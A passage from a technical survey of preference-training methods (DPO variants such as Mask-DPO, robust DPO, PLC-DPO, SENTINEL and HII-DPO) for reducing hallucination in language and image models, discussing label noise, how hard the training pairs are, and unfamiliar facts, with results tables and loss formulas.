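Chaduvula and colleagues retrained five models without the 10,000 pairs in which both responses were hallucinated and concluded that keeping those pairs gives better results. They cite Qwen2.5-14B, whose hallucination rate was 0.008 with the pairs and 0.024 without them.

The other models don't bear this out. Here are both measures for all five:

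| Model | Hallucination rate, pairs kept | Hallucination rate, pairs removed | Factuality score, pairs kept | Factuality score, pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.008 | 0.024 | 8.84 | 8.96 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.084 | 0.092 | 7.90 | 7.78 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.082 | 0.062 | 7.60 | 8.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.154 | 0.176 | 7.00 | 7.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.068 | 0.062 | 8.26 | 8.34 |

Keeping the pairs lowered the hallucination rate for three models and raised it for two, but removing them improved the average factuality score for four of the five, including Qwen2.5-14B. The differences are also small. Every hallucination rate on this test is a multiple of 0.002, which is consistent with 500 prompts. If so, the headline example compares 4 bad answers with 12.

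A mixed result makes sense, because a binary label doesn't show which of two hallucinated responses is worse. If the original ranking favoured the response with fewer errors, training on the pair teaches the model to be more factual, as in the experiment by Yao and colleagues on choosing between wrong answers. Training may have the opposite effect if the ranking favoured the more confident response. F-DPO trains on both kinds of pair without distinguishing them.

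### False sentences inside a better response

Long answers usually mix true and false statements, so training on even a correctly ordered pair can reward an error. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, each given the text before it. Raising the probability of the chosen response therefore tends to make every sentence in it more likely, including the false ones. In the same way, DPO tends to make the true sentences in the rejected response less likely.

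Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, remove those sentences from the calculation. If $c(s)$ is the factor by which the probability of sentence $s$ has changed since training began, given the text before it, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{true}(y_w)} \log c(s) \;-\; \beta \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{false}(y_l)} \log c(s)\right)\right]$$

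The first sum covers only the true sentences in the chosen response, and the second covers only the false sentences in the rejected one. Suppose the chosen response has three true sentences and one false one, while the rejected response has one true sentence and three false ones. Ordinary DPO pushes up the probability of all four chosen sentences and pushes down the probability of all four rejected ones. Mask-DPO pushes up only the three true sentences in the chosen response and pushes down only the three false ones in the rejected response. It masks the other two sentences but keeps them in the text, so the model is still trained to write true sentences after a false one.

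Gu and colleagues built the pairs by sampling several answers to each of 8,046 questions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An automatic annotator, ANAH-v2, labelled each sentence as hallucinated or not. The answer with the largest share of correct sentences became the chosen response, and the one with the smallest share became the rejected response. The test used 177 questions on topics absent from the training set, and the trained models' scores are averages over five runs.

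| | Correct sentences | Incorrect sentences | Share correct (ANAH-v2) | Share of facts correct (FactScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 461 | 476 | 49.19% | 19.43% |
| DPO without masking | 446.6 | 206.0 | 68.44% | 23.43% |
| DPO with masking | 547.6 | 161.4 | 77.53% | 25.56% |

Even without masking, DPO helped a lot. False sentences were more common in the rejected answers than in the chosen ones, so training still pushed the model towards truth overall. But the model gave slightly fewer correct sentences than before training. With masking it gave 19% more, which is consistent with ordinary DPO suppressing true sentences along with false ones.

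ANAH-v2 selected the training pairs and had been trained on questions from the same collection, so its scores may overstate the gains from both methods. The gains are much smaller by FactScore, a separate checker that counts individual facts. DPO added 19 points by ANAH-v2 and masking added another 9, compared with 4 and 2 by FactScore. By both measures, masking increased DPO's gain by about half.

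The accuracy of the labels also mattered. Gu and colleagues applied the method of Tian and colleagues to the same Llama model, using FactScore instead of ANAH-v2 to rank the answers. This version of ordinary DPO scored lower than the version ranked by ANAH-v2, both by ANAH-v2 (56.83%) and by FactScore (22.67%), even though FactScore had selected its training data. Gu and colleagues conclude that the choice of annotator clearly affects the result.

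Mask-DPO raised the FactScore from 30.29% to 39.39% on biographies, which the training data did not cover. The number of false facts per biography fell by about half, from 31.57 to 15.24, but the number of correct facts also fell, from 16.83 to 12.16. Tian and colleagues' method scored nearly as high, at 37.97%, and kept more correct facts (15.93). Gu and colleagues did not report results for their unmasked version on this test, so it is unknown how much masking contributed to the improvement.

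### How often are labels wrong, and why?

Roughly a fifth to a quarter of the labels in general preference data may be wrong, if disagreement with a reward model is a sign of error. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model trained on human labels disagreed with 25% of them in HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harm, and with 20% in TL;DR, a collection of summaries. DPO worked better overall after the researchers flipped those labels. Cho and colleagues found that a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 pairs from UltraFeedback.

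These figures measure overall preference. The researchers in these studies did not count how often annotators preferred a false answer to a true one, which is the number that matters most for hallucination. Chaduvula and colleagues could have counted this, since they labelled every response for factuality and recorded every swap. Instead, they cite earlier work for the claim that annotators often prefer confident errors, and illustrate it with the Canberra and Sydney example.

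Most of the proposed explanations involve length and confidence. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that long responses strain annotators more and so may lead to more mistakes. A long answer also contains more claims to check. *FLAME* (2024) finds that common reward functions capture factuality poorly and favour longer, more detailed responses, which promotes hallucination. Cho and colleagues identify length and confident wording as surface cues that mislead people and model judges.

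Marking hallucinated text as preferred plausibly trains models to hallucinate more, but the evidence is mostly indirect. The best support is that ordinary DPO made five of Chaduvula and colleagues' seven models hallucinate more. This is hard to explain unless the preferences systematically favoured false answers, because random errors would only have weakened the training, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

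### A loss that corrects for random flips

Checking every response is expensive, so some researchers change the loss instead. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label is wrong with the same known probability $\varepsilon$, which must be below one half. Write $\ell(a, b)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected. Their loss is

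$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

The corrected loss takes $1-\varepsilon$ times the loss for the labeled order, subtracts $\varepsilon$ times the loss for the opposite order, and divides the result by $1-2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that a label is wrong. Let $A$ be the loss for the true order of a pair and $B$ the loss for the reverse. The numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)A - \varepsilon B$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$, when the label is right, and $(1-\varepsilon)B - \varepsilon A$ with probability $\varepsilon$, when it is wrong. On average the $B$ terms cancel and $(1-2\varepsilon)A$ remains, so dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ gives exactly the loss on clean data.

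The robust loss adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the weight of every pair, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of wrong labels. With 20% wrong labels and beta at 0.5, ordinary DPO stops improving once it has raised the odds of faithful over hallucinated text 16-fold. At that point, correct pairs have a weight of 0.2 and wrong ones 0.8, but correct pairs are four times as common, so their effects cancel. The robust loss adds 1/3 to each weight. The correct pairs then have a total effect of $0.8 \times 0.53 = 0.43$ and the wrong ones $0.2 \times 1.13 = 0.23$, so the model keeps learning to favor faithful text.

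Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as ordinary DPO needs on clean labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. That is about 2.8 times as many pairs when 20% of labels are wrong, and 25 times as many when 40% are.

Robust DPO was tested in two experiments, neither of which measured hallucination. In the first, GPT-2 large was trained to write positive film reviews using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 on a sentiment classifier, after dipping to 0.72 during training, compared with 0.99 when trained on clean labels. Robust DPO stayed at 0.99 throughout. Conservative DPO, an older correction that adds some of the loss for the reversed label where robust DPO subtracts it, scored 0.83, which was worse than no correction. The second experiment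 used Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, with an assumed flip rate of 10%. Robust DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over the supervised fine-tuned model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO.

### Why the correction can backfire on factual errors

Robust DPO assumes that labels are flipped at random, as the sentiment labels were, but preferences for confident errors concentrate on particular kinds of question. In the earlier example of questions on which annotators choose the false answer 60% of the time, ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate from 30% to about 49%. Robust DPO, with $\varepsilon$ set to an overall error rate of 20%, would raise it to about 63%, because it assumes that most labels are right on every kind of question and so strengthens the majority preference, which here is for the false answer.

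Xu and colleagues try to avoid this by estimating the probability that each pair's label is flipped. They cite an earlier finding that flipping 10% more of the labels can cut a model's win rate by 30%. Their method predicts the flip probability from the length of the two responses, how probable the model finds them, and how far training has already separated them. If the estimate exceeds one half, the training step reverses direction. A long, hard-to-read pair may well have an unreliable label, but none of these features shows whether a response is correct about a fact such as the capital of Australia.

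### Letting the model judge its own labels

Cho and colleagues' method, PLC-DPO, also works without outside checks. It treats each pair as a mixture of three possibilities: a clean label that training should follow, a flipped one that it should reverse, and a tie that should have little influence. The evidence is the pair's margin $m = \beta \log\left(c(y_w)/c(y_l)\right)$, which is positive if training has so far moved the model towards the label and negative if it has moved the model away. PLC-DPO compares each margin with the recent average and divides by the recent spread to get a standardised value $z$. The weights of the three possibilities are then proportional to

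$$q_{\text{clean}} \propto p_{\text{clean}}\, e^{z/\tau_1}, \qquad q_{\text{flip}} \propto p_{\text{flip}}\, e^{-z/\tau_1}, \qquad q_{\text{tie}} \propto p_{\text{tie}}\, e^{-|z|/\tau_2}$$

where each $p$ is a fixed starting weight, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ control how sharply the evidence counts. The loss combines $-\log\sigma(m)$ for a clean label, $-\log\sigma(-m)$ for a flipped one and $\log(1+e^{|m|})$ for a tie, which discourages any large gap between the two responses. With equal starting weights and the settings from the main experiments, a pair one standard deviation below average would count as 91% flipped, 6% tied and 2% clean. Training begins with ordinary DPO and phases the correction in, because the margins mean little at first.

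Ties matter for hallucination because many pairs contain two equally faithful responses. Training the model to prefer one of them can only teach it something other than faithfulness, such as style. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the pairs with exact ties, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons against ordinary DPO trained on the same data.

They also flipped labels at random and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with several methods designed for noisy preferences. The table gives each method's win rate against a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels, using the 80 Vicuna test prompts. ROPO filters out suspicious pairs during training, and Dr. DPO is Wu and colleagues' method.

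| Labels flipped | PLC-DPO | ROPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 59% | 53% |
| 5% | 67% | 56% | 51% |
| 10% | 66% | 55% | 46% |
| 20% | 71% | 65% | 43% |
| 30% | 62% | 57% | 34% |

With 80 prompts, a difference of a few points means little, but PLC-DPO clearly held up better than Dr. DPO. ROPO also held up, and it and PLC-DPO were close in a larger test with Qwen2.5-7B. On one dataset, ORPO-mix-40k, PLC-DPO's win rate against ordinary DPO trained on the same labels was 50.9% with no added flips, 60.5% at a flip rate of 20% and 69.5% at 30%. ROPO scored 50.3%, 62.0% and 68.7%. The paper also compares PLC-DPO with a method labelled "rDPO", the usual abbreviation for robust DPO, but its experiments section cites a paper about response length for that method, so it is unclear whether the comparison included robust DPO.

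All of these results are win rates, usually judged by a reward model that scores overall quality, so they don't show whether PLC-DPO reduces hallucination. If reward models favour long, detailed answers, as *FLAME* reports, a model could win more often while making more false claims.

Evidence is also mixed on whether PLC-DPO finds the wrong labels. With 20% of labels flipped at random, it gave the flipped pairs an average flip weight of 0.47, against 0.20 for the rest. But when Cho and colleagues flipped only hard pairs, at a rate of 5%, the flipped pairs got a lower weight (0.07) than the untouched ones (0.28). The flipped pairs got the higher weight only at a rate of 30%. This may be partly because $z$ compares each pair with the average, so some pairs will always look flipped, even in clean data.

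Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can be misleading when the model and its reference copy share systematic errors. A widespread misconception could cause this. If most annotators prefer "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, training moves the model towards that answer, and the few pairs that correctly favour Canberra end up with negative margins. PLC-DPO would then treat those correct labels as flipped and reverse them. F-DPO would keep them, provided that GPT-4o-mini correctly identified Canberra as the capital.

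## How wrong, and how similar in wording, should the rejected response be?

A rejected response seems to be most useful when it contains an error the model is likely to make and otherwise resembles the chosen one. The model learns little from avoiding an error that is too obvious, and one that is too subtle may not be an error. Most of the evidence comes from models that describe images, because object detectors can check whether a described object is in the picture. In those tests, training on pairs that were moderately hard to tell apart often worked best, though not consistently, and training on pairs that differ in one sentence clearly worked better than training on pairs of whole descriptions.

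### Obvious errors and doubtful ones

Suppose a correct summary of an article says the FDA approved a vaccine in 2019. A rejected copy that gives the year as 1719 is easy to tell from the correct one, but the model would almost never write 1719, so making it less probable prevents few real mistakes. A copy that says 2018 contains a mistake the model is more likely to make. But if the article also mentions a conditional approval in 2018, the rejected summary isn't clearly wrong.

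An early method for image descriptions shows how details that may be correct can be marked as errors in the data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, had GPT-4 compare a model's descriptions with human annotations of the images. For a photograph of skiers, GPT-4 marked the trees, blue sky and clouds as hallucinated because the annotations didn't mention them. Annotators rarely list everything, so these details may well have been in the picture. In a check of about 250 sentences, GPT-4's judgments were 88% accurate with the ordinary annotations and 96% accurate after people added more facts. The researchers added those facts only for test images, so perhaps one in eight judgments in the training data was wrong.

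### Sorting pairs by difficulty

*DA-DPO* tested the effect of difficulty directly on 180,000 pairs of responses about images. The researchers estimated the gap between the two responses in each pair in two ways. One used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The other used the probability that LLaVA-1.5, an open model that takes images and text, gave each response. They sorted the pairs by gap, divided them into quarters and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on each quarter separately with ordinary DPO.

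The table shows the percentage of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object on two benchmarks. Before training, the model's rates were 54.7% on Object HalBench and 36.4% on AMBER. After training on the whole dataset, they were 43.3% and 35.7%.

| Pairs used | Object HalBench, CLIP gap | Object HalBench, LLaVA gap | AMBER, CLIP gap | AMBER, LLaVA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap (0–25%) | 41.3 | 46.7 | 37.6 | 35.4 |
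| 25–50% | 43.0 | 42.3 | 37.5 | 32.3 |
| 50–75% | 51.0 | 48.3 | 37.9 | 30.5 |
| Largest gap (75–100%) | 52.7 | 46.3 | 38.9 | 32.4 |

The paper concludes that the 25–50% quarter reduces hallucination most. That quarter is best in two of the four columns, one of them by only 0.1 points. The clearest pattern is in the first column, where the two quarters with the smallest gaps did far better than the other two. The researchers suggest that correct answers among the rejected ones weakened the smallest-gap quarter's results, but they didn't check any of the rejected answers.

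"Smallest gap" is also a misleading name, because the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's and can be negative. CLIP scored the chosen response higher in 77% of pairs, and LLaVA assigned it a higher probability in 64%. If the quarters follow the formula, the estimate favoured the rejected response in almost every pair in the smallest-gap quarter. LLaVA's estimate also favoured the rejected response in nearly half of the next quarter, which did best on Object HalBench. The pairs in which LLaVA assigned the hallucinated response a higher probability than the faithful one targeted errors it was likely to make. Length complicates this, because a longer response has a lower total probability whether or not it is true.

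Discarding easy pairs didn't help consistently. Removing the easiest 10%, 25% and 50% gave hallucination rates of 39.0, 38.3 and 42.7 on Object HalBench. DA-DPO instead keeps every pair and multiplies beta by a factor that runs from 1 for the hardest to 2 for the easiest. A larger beta gives a pair more influence on training at first, but that influence fades sooner. With the paper's base beta of 0.2, the easiest pairs start with twice the influence of the hardest. They have less influence only after the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown about 82-fold.

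Compared with ordinary DPO, DA-DPO lowered the hallucination rate from 43.3 to 39.7 on Object HalBench and from 35.7 to 28.0 on AMBER. But the ordinary run used a beta of 0.1, while DA-DPO's averaged about 0.3. Ordinary DPO with a beta of 0.3 scored 29.4 on AMBER, so most of DA-DPO's gain there may come from the larger beta. On Object HalBench it scored 45.3, so DA-DPO still did better on that benchmark.

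### Avoiding the very worst responses

In a test on text models, the most extreme pairs were again not the best. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. They compared the usual practice of choosing the highest-scoring response and rejecting the lowest with pairs drawn from seven positions in the distribution of scores, which has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. These positions gave 21 kinds of pair, and they trained four models on each kind.

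The best pairs usually had a chosen response at $\mu+2\sigma$ and a rejected one at $\mu-2\sigma$. Training on such pairs gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points higher than training on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Moving the rejected response up to $\mu+\sigma$ cut the win rate to 34.6%. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses also gave the lowest training loss, as one would expect if those pairs were too easy.

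A response at $\mu-2\sigma$ is still very poor. If the scores are normally distributed, only about five of the 200 responses score lower, so the result supports skipping the few worst responses rather than choosing ones with subtle errors. The exact position may not matter much. For practical use, Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the worst of five random responses as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$. This worked well, even though the worst of five is on average only about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean in a normal distribution.

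This is compatible with Pan and colleagues' finding that worse rejected responses help slightly, since their worst tier was also the worst of five. Neither result shows much about how false a rejected response should be, because a reward model may give a low score to an answer that is rude or off-topic but entirely true.

### Weighting errors by severity

In *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues call an error more severe if the model fails to recognise it. In their method, HD-DPO, GPT-4V first finds the errors in a model's description and corrects them with as few changes as possible. The researchers then ask the model whether each false sentence contains a hallucination. The sentence gets 0.5 if the model recognises the error unaided, 1 if it needs GPT-4V's explanation, and 1.5 if it misses the error even with the explanation.

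They multiply this by 1 for a single type of error, plus 0.5 for each further type, and by another 1.2 if an object is wrong. In the paper's example, a model wrote that a child was sitting behind a woman when two children were sitting next to her. The number and the position were both wrong and the model didn't notice, so the sentence scored $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$. A black car described as blue, which the model did recognise as an error, scored 0.5. The severity of the whole response, $s$, is the average over its false sentences, weighted by length. It enters the loss only on the rejected side:

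$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HD}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log c(y_w) - s\,\beta \log c(y_l)\right)\right]$$

Unless $s$ is 1, this loss depends on more than the gap between the responses. For example, when $s$ is 2, halving the probability of both responses lowers the loss. That could worsen likelihood displacement, because the two descriptions are nearly identical.

Severity weighting contributed only a small part of the improvement on CHAIR, a measure of false objects in descriptions. LLaVA-1.5 scored 47.3 before training and 6.1 after ordinary DPO on 5,000 random images. Selecting images that the model described inconsistently lowered the score to 5.6, severity weighting to 4.5, and extra attention to the relevant parts of the image to 4.1. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images, severity weighting cut the hallucination rate from 49% to 44%, a difference of about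 five answers.

### When style reveals the answer

Pairs can also be too easy to tell apart because the responses differ in style, as Lakara and colleagues suspected of their heavily rewritten summaries. If GPT-4 corrects a model's description, for instance, the chosen response is partly in GPT-4's style and the rejected one is in the model's own. Zhao and colleagues identified this problem in 2023. In their method, HA-DPO, GPT-4 rewrote both descriptions three times without changing the details, so that both were in GPT-4's style.

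The ablation measured repetition by the share of four-word sequences in a description that were distinct. For the image model MiniGPT-4, this share was 98% before training. With beta at 0.1, it fell to 26% when the preferred and rejected responses differed in style and 90% when they matched. With beta at 1, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, it was 92% and 95%. A mismatch in style can therefore make a model's writing much more repetitive, but the ablation didn't test whether it also leaves more hallucinations.

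Rewriting both descriptions didn't remove every clue. In the skiing example, GPT-4's correction dropped the trees, sky and clouds. Its first rewrite of the rejected description has 83 words, while that of the chosen one has 38. If many pairs were like this, the model could learn to prefer short descriptions. *DA-DPO* lists an HA-DPO model that mentioned 33.6% of the objects in AMBER's images, compared with 51.0% for the untrained model, though it notes that the figures aren't directly comparable.

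HA-DPO reduced hallucination modestly. By its developers' own measure, the share of false sentences in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions fell from 36.7% to 34.0%. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later reported that HA-DPO lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 52.7 to 37.0. The paper's own method, SENTINEL, lowered it to 4.3 with the model's original wording and to 4.8 when GPT-4 rewrote both sides of each pair. Rewriting therefore did little harm there, and HA-DPO's weaker result probably has other causes, such as its doubtful labels and its use of whole descriptions. The comparison didn't include pairs with mismatched styles.

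Removing some of the evidence can help reveal whether a model relies on shortcuts such as style. A model that prefers a response because the evidence supports it should prefer it less strongly without that evidence, while a preference for style should stay the same. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, gave models an image with a helpful caption and measured the strength of their preference, $\beta\log\left(c(y_w)/c(y_l)\right)$, with and without the caption. After training with DPO or either of two variants, the difference was usually close to zero. Models with larger differences hallucinated less.

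Ko and colleagues call this context blindness, but the result could have other causes. The model still had the image, which may have contained everything in the caption. The measure also covers only what changed during training, so a model that already made good use of captions would score zero if training strengthened its preference equally with and without them.

### Pairs that share a beginning

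SENTINEL avoids most differences in style by having the model write both responses in a pair, one sentence at a time. The model samples several possible next sentences, and a program lists the objects in each. Two object detectors then search the image for them. A sentence is hallucinated if it mentions an object that neither detector can find, and clean if both find every object it mentions. SENTINEL leaves out objects on which the detectors disagree. A clean sentence becomes the chosen response and a hallucinated one the rejected response. The program then adds the clean sentence to the description and repeats the process.

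For a photograph of a bathroom with no visible sink, a pair might look like this:

| Part of the description | Text |
|---|---|
| Shared beginning | A small bathroom has white tiles and a large mirror. |
| Chosen sentence | A blue towel hangs beside the mirror. |
| Rejected sentence | A white sink stands below the mirror. |

The shared beginning has no effect on the loss. If $p$ is the beginning, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the chosen and rejected sentences, then

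$$\log\frac{c(p, s_w)}{c(p, s_l)} = \log\frac{c(p)\,c(s_w \mid p)}{c(p)\,c(s_l \mid p)} = \log\frac{c(s_w \mid p)}{c(s_l \mid p)}$$

Training acts only on the sentences that differ between the preferred and rejected responses, except when identical text follows a difference. If a false date is planted in the middle of a summary, the later words are the same in both versions but follow different text. Their probabilities therefore don't cancel exactly, and training acts on them too.

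*HII-DPO* uses the same kind of pair but selects images on which the model is especially likely to hallucinate. A program covers an object until a detector can no longer find it, then has the model describe the image ten times. It keeps the image if the model mentions the missing object in at least five of the ten. Models often mention a missing sink in a bathroom or a missing train on a railway because these objects usually appear there.

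Both papers varied how they built the pairs and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on each version. These are the rates on Object HalBench:

| Training data | Descriptions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|
| None | 52.7% |
| SENTINEL | 4.3% |
| SENTINEL, disputed objects treated as hallucinated | 8.3% |
| SENTINEL, disputed objects treated as present | 10.3% |
| SENTINEL, whole descriptions | 10.1% |
| SENTINEL, hallucinated sentences in the shared beginning | 14.3% |
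| HII-DPO | 4.0% |
| HII-DPO, randomly chosen objects covered | 9.3% |
| HII-DPO, whole descriptions | 12.5% |

Treating the disputed objects as hallucinated nearly doubled the hallucination rate, which is the most direct evidence that doubtful errors do harm. The result with randomly covered objects supports the other half of the trade-off, because the model learned more from errors it was prone to make than from arbitrary ones. On HII-DPO's own benchmark of covered objects, the model mentioned the missing object in 68.6% of descriptions before training, 37.2% after training with random covering, and 18.8% after training with the selected images.

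Sentence pairs worked better than pairs of whole descriptions in both papers, but the pairs differed in more than length. Peng and colleagues matched whole descriptions containing as few hallucinations as possible with ones containing as many as possible, so the difference within those pairs was also more obvious. In HII-DPO, each image usually gave one pair of whole descriptions but several pairs of sentences.

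The difference between the two methods' best scores, 4.3% and 4.0%, is negligible because it amounts to one description on a benchmark of 300. SENTINEL doesn't seem to have improved the score by making the descriptions less detailed, since GPT-4o-mini rated them slightly more detailed than the untrained model's (8.32 out of 10 against 8.21).

### Does training on one kind of error carry over?

The methods cover different errors:

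| Method | Errors in the rejected responses |
|---|---|
| HA-DPO | Any detail that GPT-4 considers unsupported by the image's annotations |
| HD-DPO | Objects, attributes, positions, actions, numbers and a miscellaneous group |
| SENTINEL | Objects that two detectors cannot find |
| HII-DPO | Absent objects from 80 common categories |
| DA-DPO | Whatever errors the existing dataset contains |

To see whether training on one type affects others, Xu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with HD-DPO on 1,000 examples of a single type at a time. CHAIR counts only false objects, but the score fell whatever the type:

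| Type of error in training | CHAIR score |
|---|---|
| No training | 47.3 |
| Objects | 36.7 |
| Attributes, such as colour | 37.7 |
| Miscellaneous | 38.6 |
| Numbers | 40.7 |
| Positions | 42.0 |
| Actions | 43.0 |

Training on rejected responses with wrong attributes reduced false objects almost as much as training on ones with false objects did. But on MMHal-Bench, training on attributes left the hallucination rate at 58%, while training on objects or positions lowered it to 53%. Some of the drop in CHAIR scores, which measure false objects, may come from the model becoming more cautious in general.

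SENTINEL's data target only objects, but training on them improved scores for every type of error on AMBER's questions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100, rose by 6.3 points for the existence of objects, 4.9 for numbers, 3.6 for attributes, 2.9 for relations and 1.0 for actions. Training on one type of error can therefore help with others, though the gain was largest for the type the data covered.

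### Would the results hold for text?

Apart from the reward-position test, all the new results in this section come from image models, but some of the reasoning applies to any text. A shared beginning cancels in the DPO loss whatever the subject, and a language model can learn style from summaries as easily as from image descriptions. In related work on text models, Gu and colleagues increased DPO's gain in factuality by working with individual sentences, and Duong and colleagues found that rejected responses worked badly when they contained too little or too much error.

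The gains may be smaller on newer models. Most of the image results are for LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that hallucinated an object in more than half of its descriptions. The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B started at 15.0% on Object HalBench, and SENTINEL lowered that to 4.7%.

Checking is also harder for text than for images. A detector can look for a sink in a photograph, but deciding whether an article supports the claim that officials were reluctant to act takes judgment. If automatic checkers often gave conflicting results on such claims, discarding every disputed claim would remove many of the subtle errors that make preference pairs useful.

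HII-DPO's way of finding likely errors has a plausible equivalent in text. Researchers could delete a fact from an article, such as the year of an election, and ask a model for several summaries. If the model often supplied the missing year, those summaries would make good rejected responses for training faithfulness, even when the year was correct.

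## Should the preferred responses stay within what the model already knows?

A correct response can be bad training data if it states facts the model doesn't know. Making that response more probable may teach the model to assert facts of that kind whether it knows them or not. In the clearest test with DPO, pairs the model wrote itself worked far better than pairs from another model, and true responses written using a reference document made the model less accurate than it was before training. Length is a serious alternative explanation for that drop, because the model trained on those responses also gave much longer answers. Some researchers have since replaced fixed pairs with scoring the model's new responses throughout training, so the result depends on the scorer instead.

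### How a true answer can teach guessing

Suppose the prompt in a preference pair asks for a biography of a little-known botanist, and the chosen response correctly gives her birthplace as Ghent. If her name never appeared in the model's earlier training data, the model can lower the loss by memorising this fact, which won't help with other botanists. It can also lower the loss by learning to name a plausible city whenever a question is about an obscure person, and it will then do the same on new questions.

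Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, described this habit as a "blind guess". It is the one distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar training examples, whatever the question:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,\,s_i)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples and $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for prompt $x_i$. In SFT, the blind guess is the mix of answers attached to those examples. Kang and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions. When the target answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, the model's answers to unfamiliar test questions drifted towards the same split.

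They also trained the model on trivia. When they trained it to give the correct answer to every question, it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When they trained it to reply "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, it increasingly gave that reply instead. Using "I don't know" as the target for the same number of randomly chosen questions didn't make the model's replies depend on familiarity.

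Two months later, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the damage to facts the model already had. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S with ten different sets of examples, collected 17 answers each time, and called a fact unknown if none of the answers was right. They then ran SFT on mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown ones much more slowly, and its accuracy on test questions fell as it did so. A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

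$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the same for unknown facts. With an evenly split training set, learning only the known half gives about 40.6%, and learning everything gives about 36.4%. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because by then the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones.

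The most familiar facts weren't the best training data either. Test accuracy was 40.5% after training on facts that the model always got right and 43.6% after training on facts that it only sometimes got right. This is encouraging for preference pairs made by sampling several responses and choosing the most accurate, since the chosen response will often contain facts that the model only sometimes gets right.

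Gekhman and colleagues studied only SFT and left DPO to later work. The same year, *FLAME* addressed the concern in preference training and found that using responses the model had written itself improved factual accuracy.

### Why new facts damage old ones

Recent work has confirmed the effect in SFT and found a different cause for part of it. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. The model's accuracy on other facts it had reliably known fell about 15 points from its peak, but it stayed stable when the researchers left out the unknown facts.

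To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers. The model lost 39 points of accuracy on real places after learning a million realistic names, but at most 4 points after learning random identifiers at any scale. If the model had only been learning to guess, both kinds of name should have reduced its accuracy by similar amounts. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

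Interference makes a model forget facts it knew, such as that Milan is in Italy, while blind guessing produces wrong answers to questions it never knew how to answer. Training on a chosen response that is true but unfamiliar to the model could cause both kinds of error.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2 by penalising the model for moving away from the output of an earlier copy of itself. DPO also has a frozen reference model, but its training loss measures change only on the responses in the preference pairs, so it doesn't directly protect the answers to other questions.

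### Three sources for the same pairs

The best evidence on DPO itself comes from an experiment by Gu and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs from three sources. In the standard version, Llama wrote both responses. In the second, InternLM2-7B wrote both. In the third, Llama wrote both, but it had a reference document in its prompt only when writing the candidates for the chosen response. The scores are for the same 177 test questions as before.

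| Source of the pairs | Correct sentences | Incorrect sentences | Share correct (ANAH-v2) | Share of facts correct (FactScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
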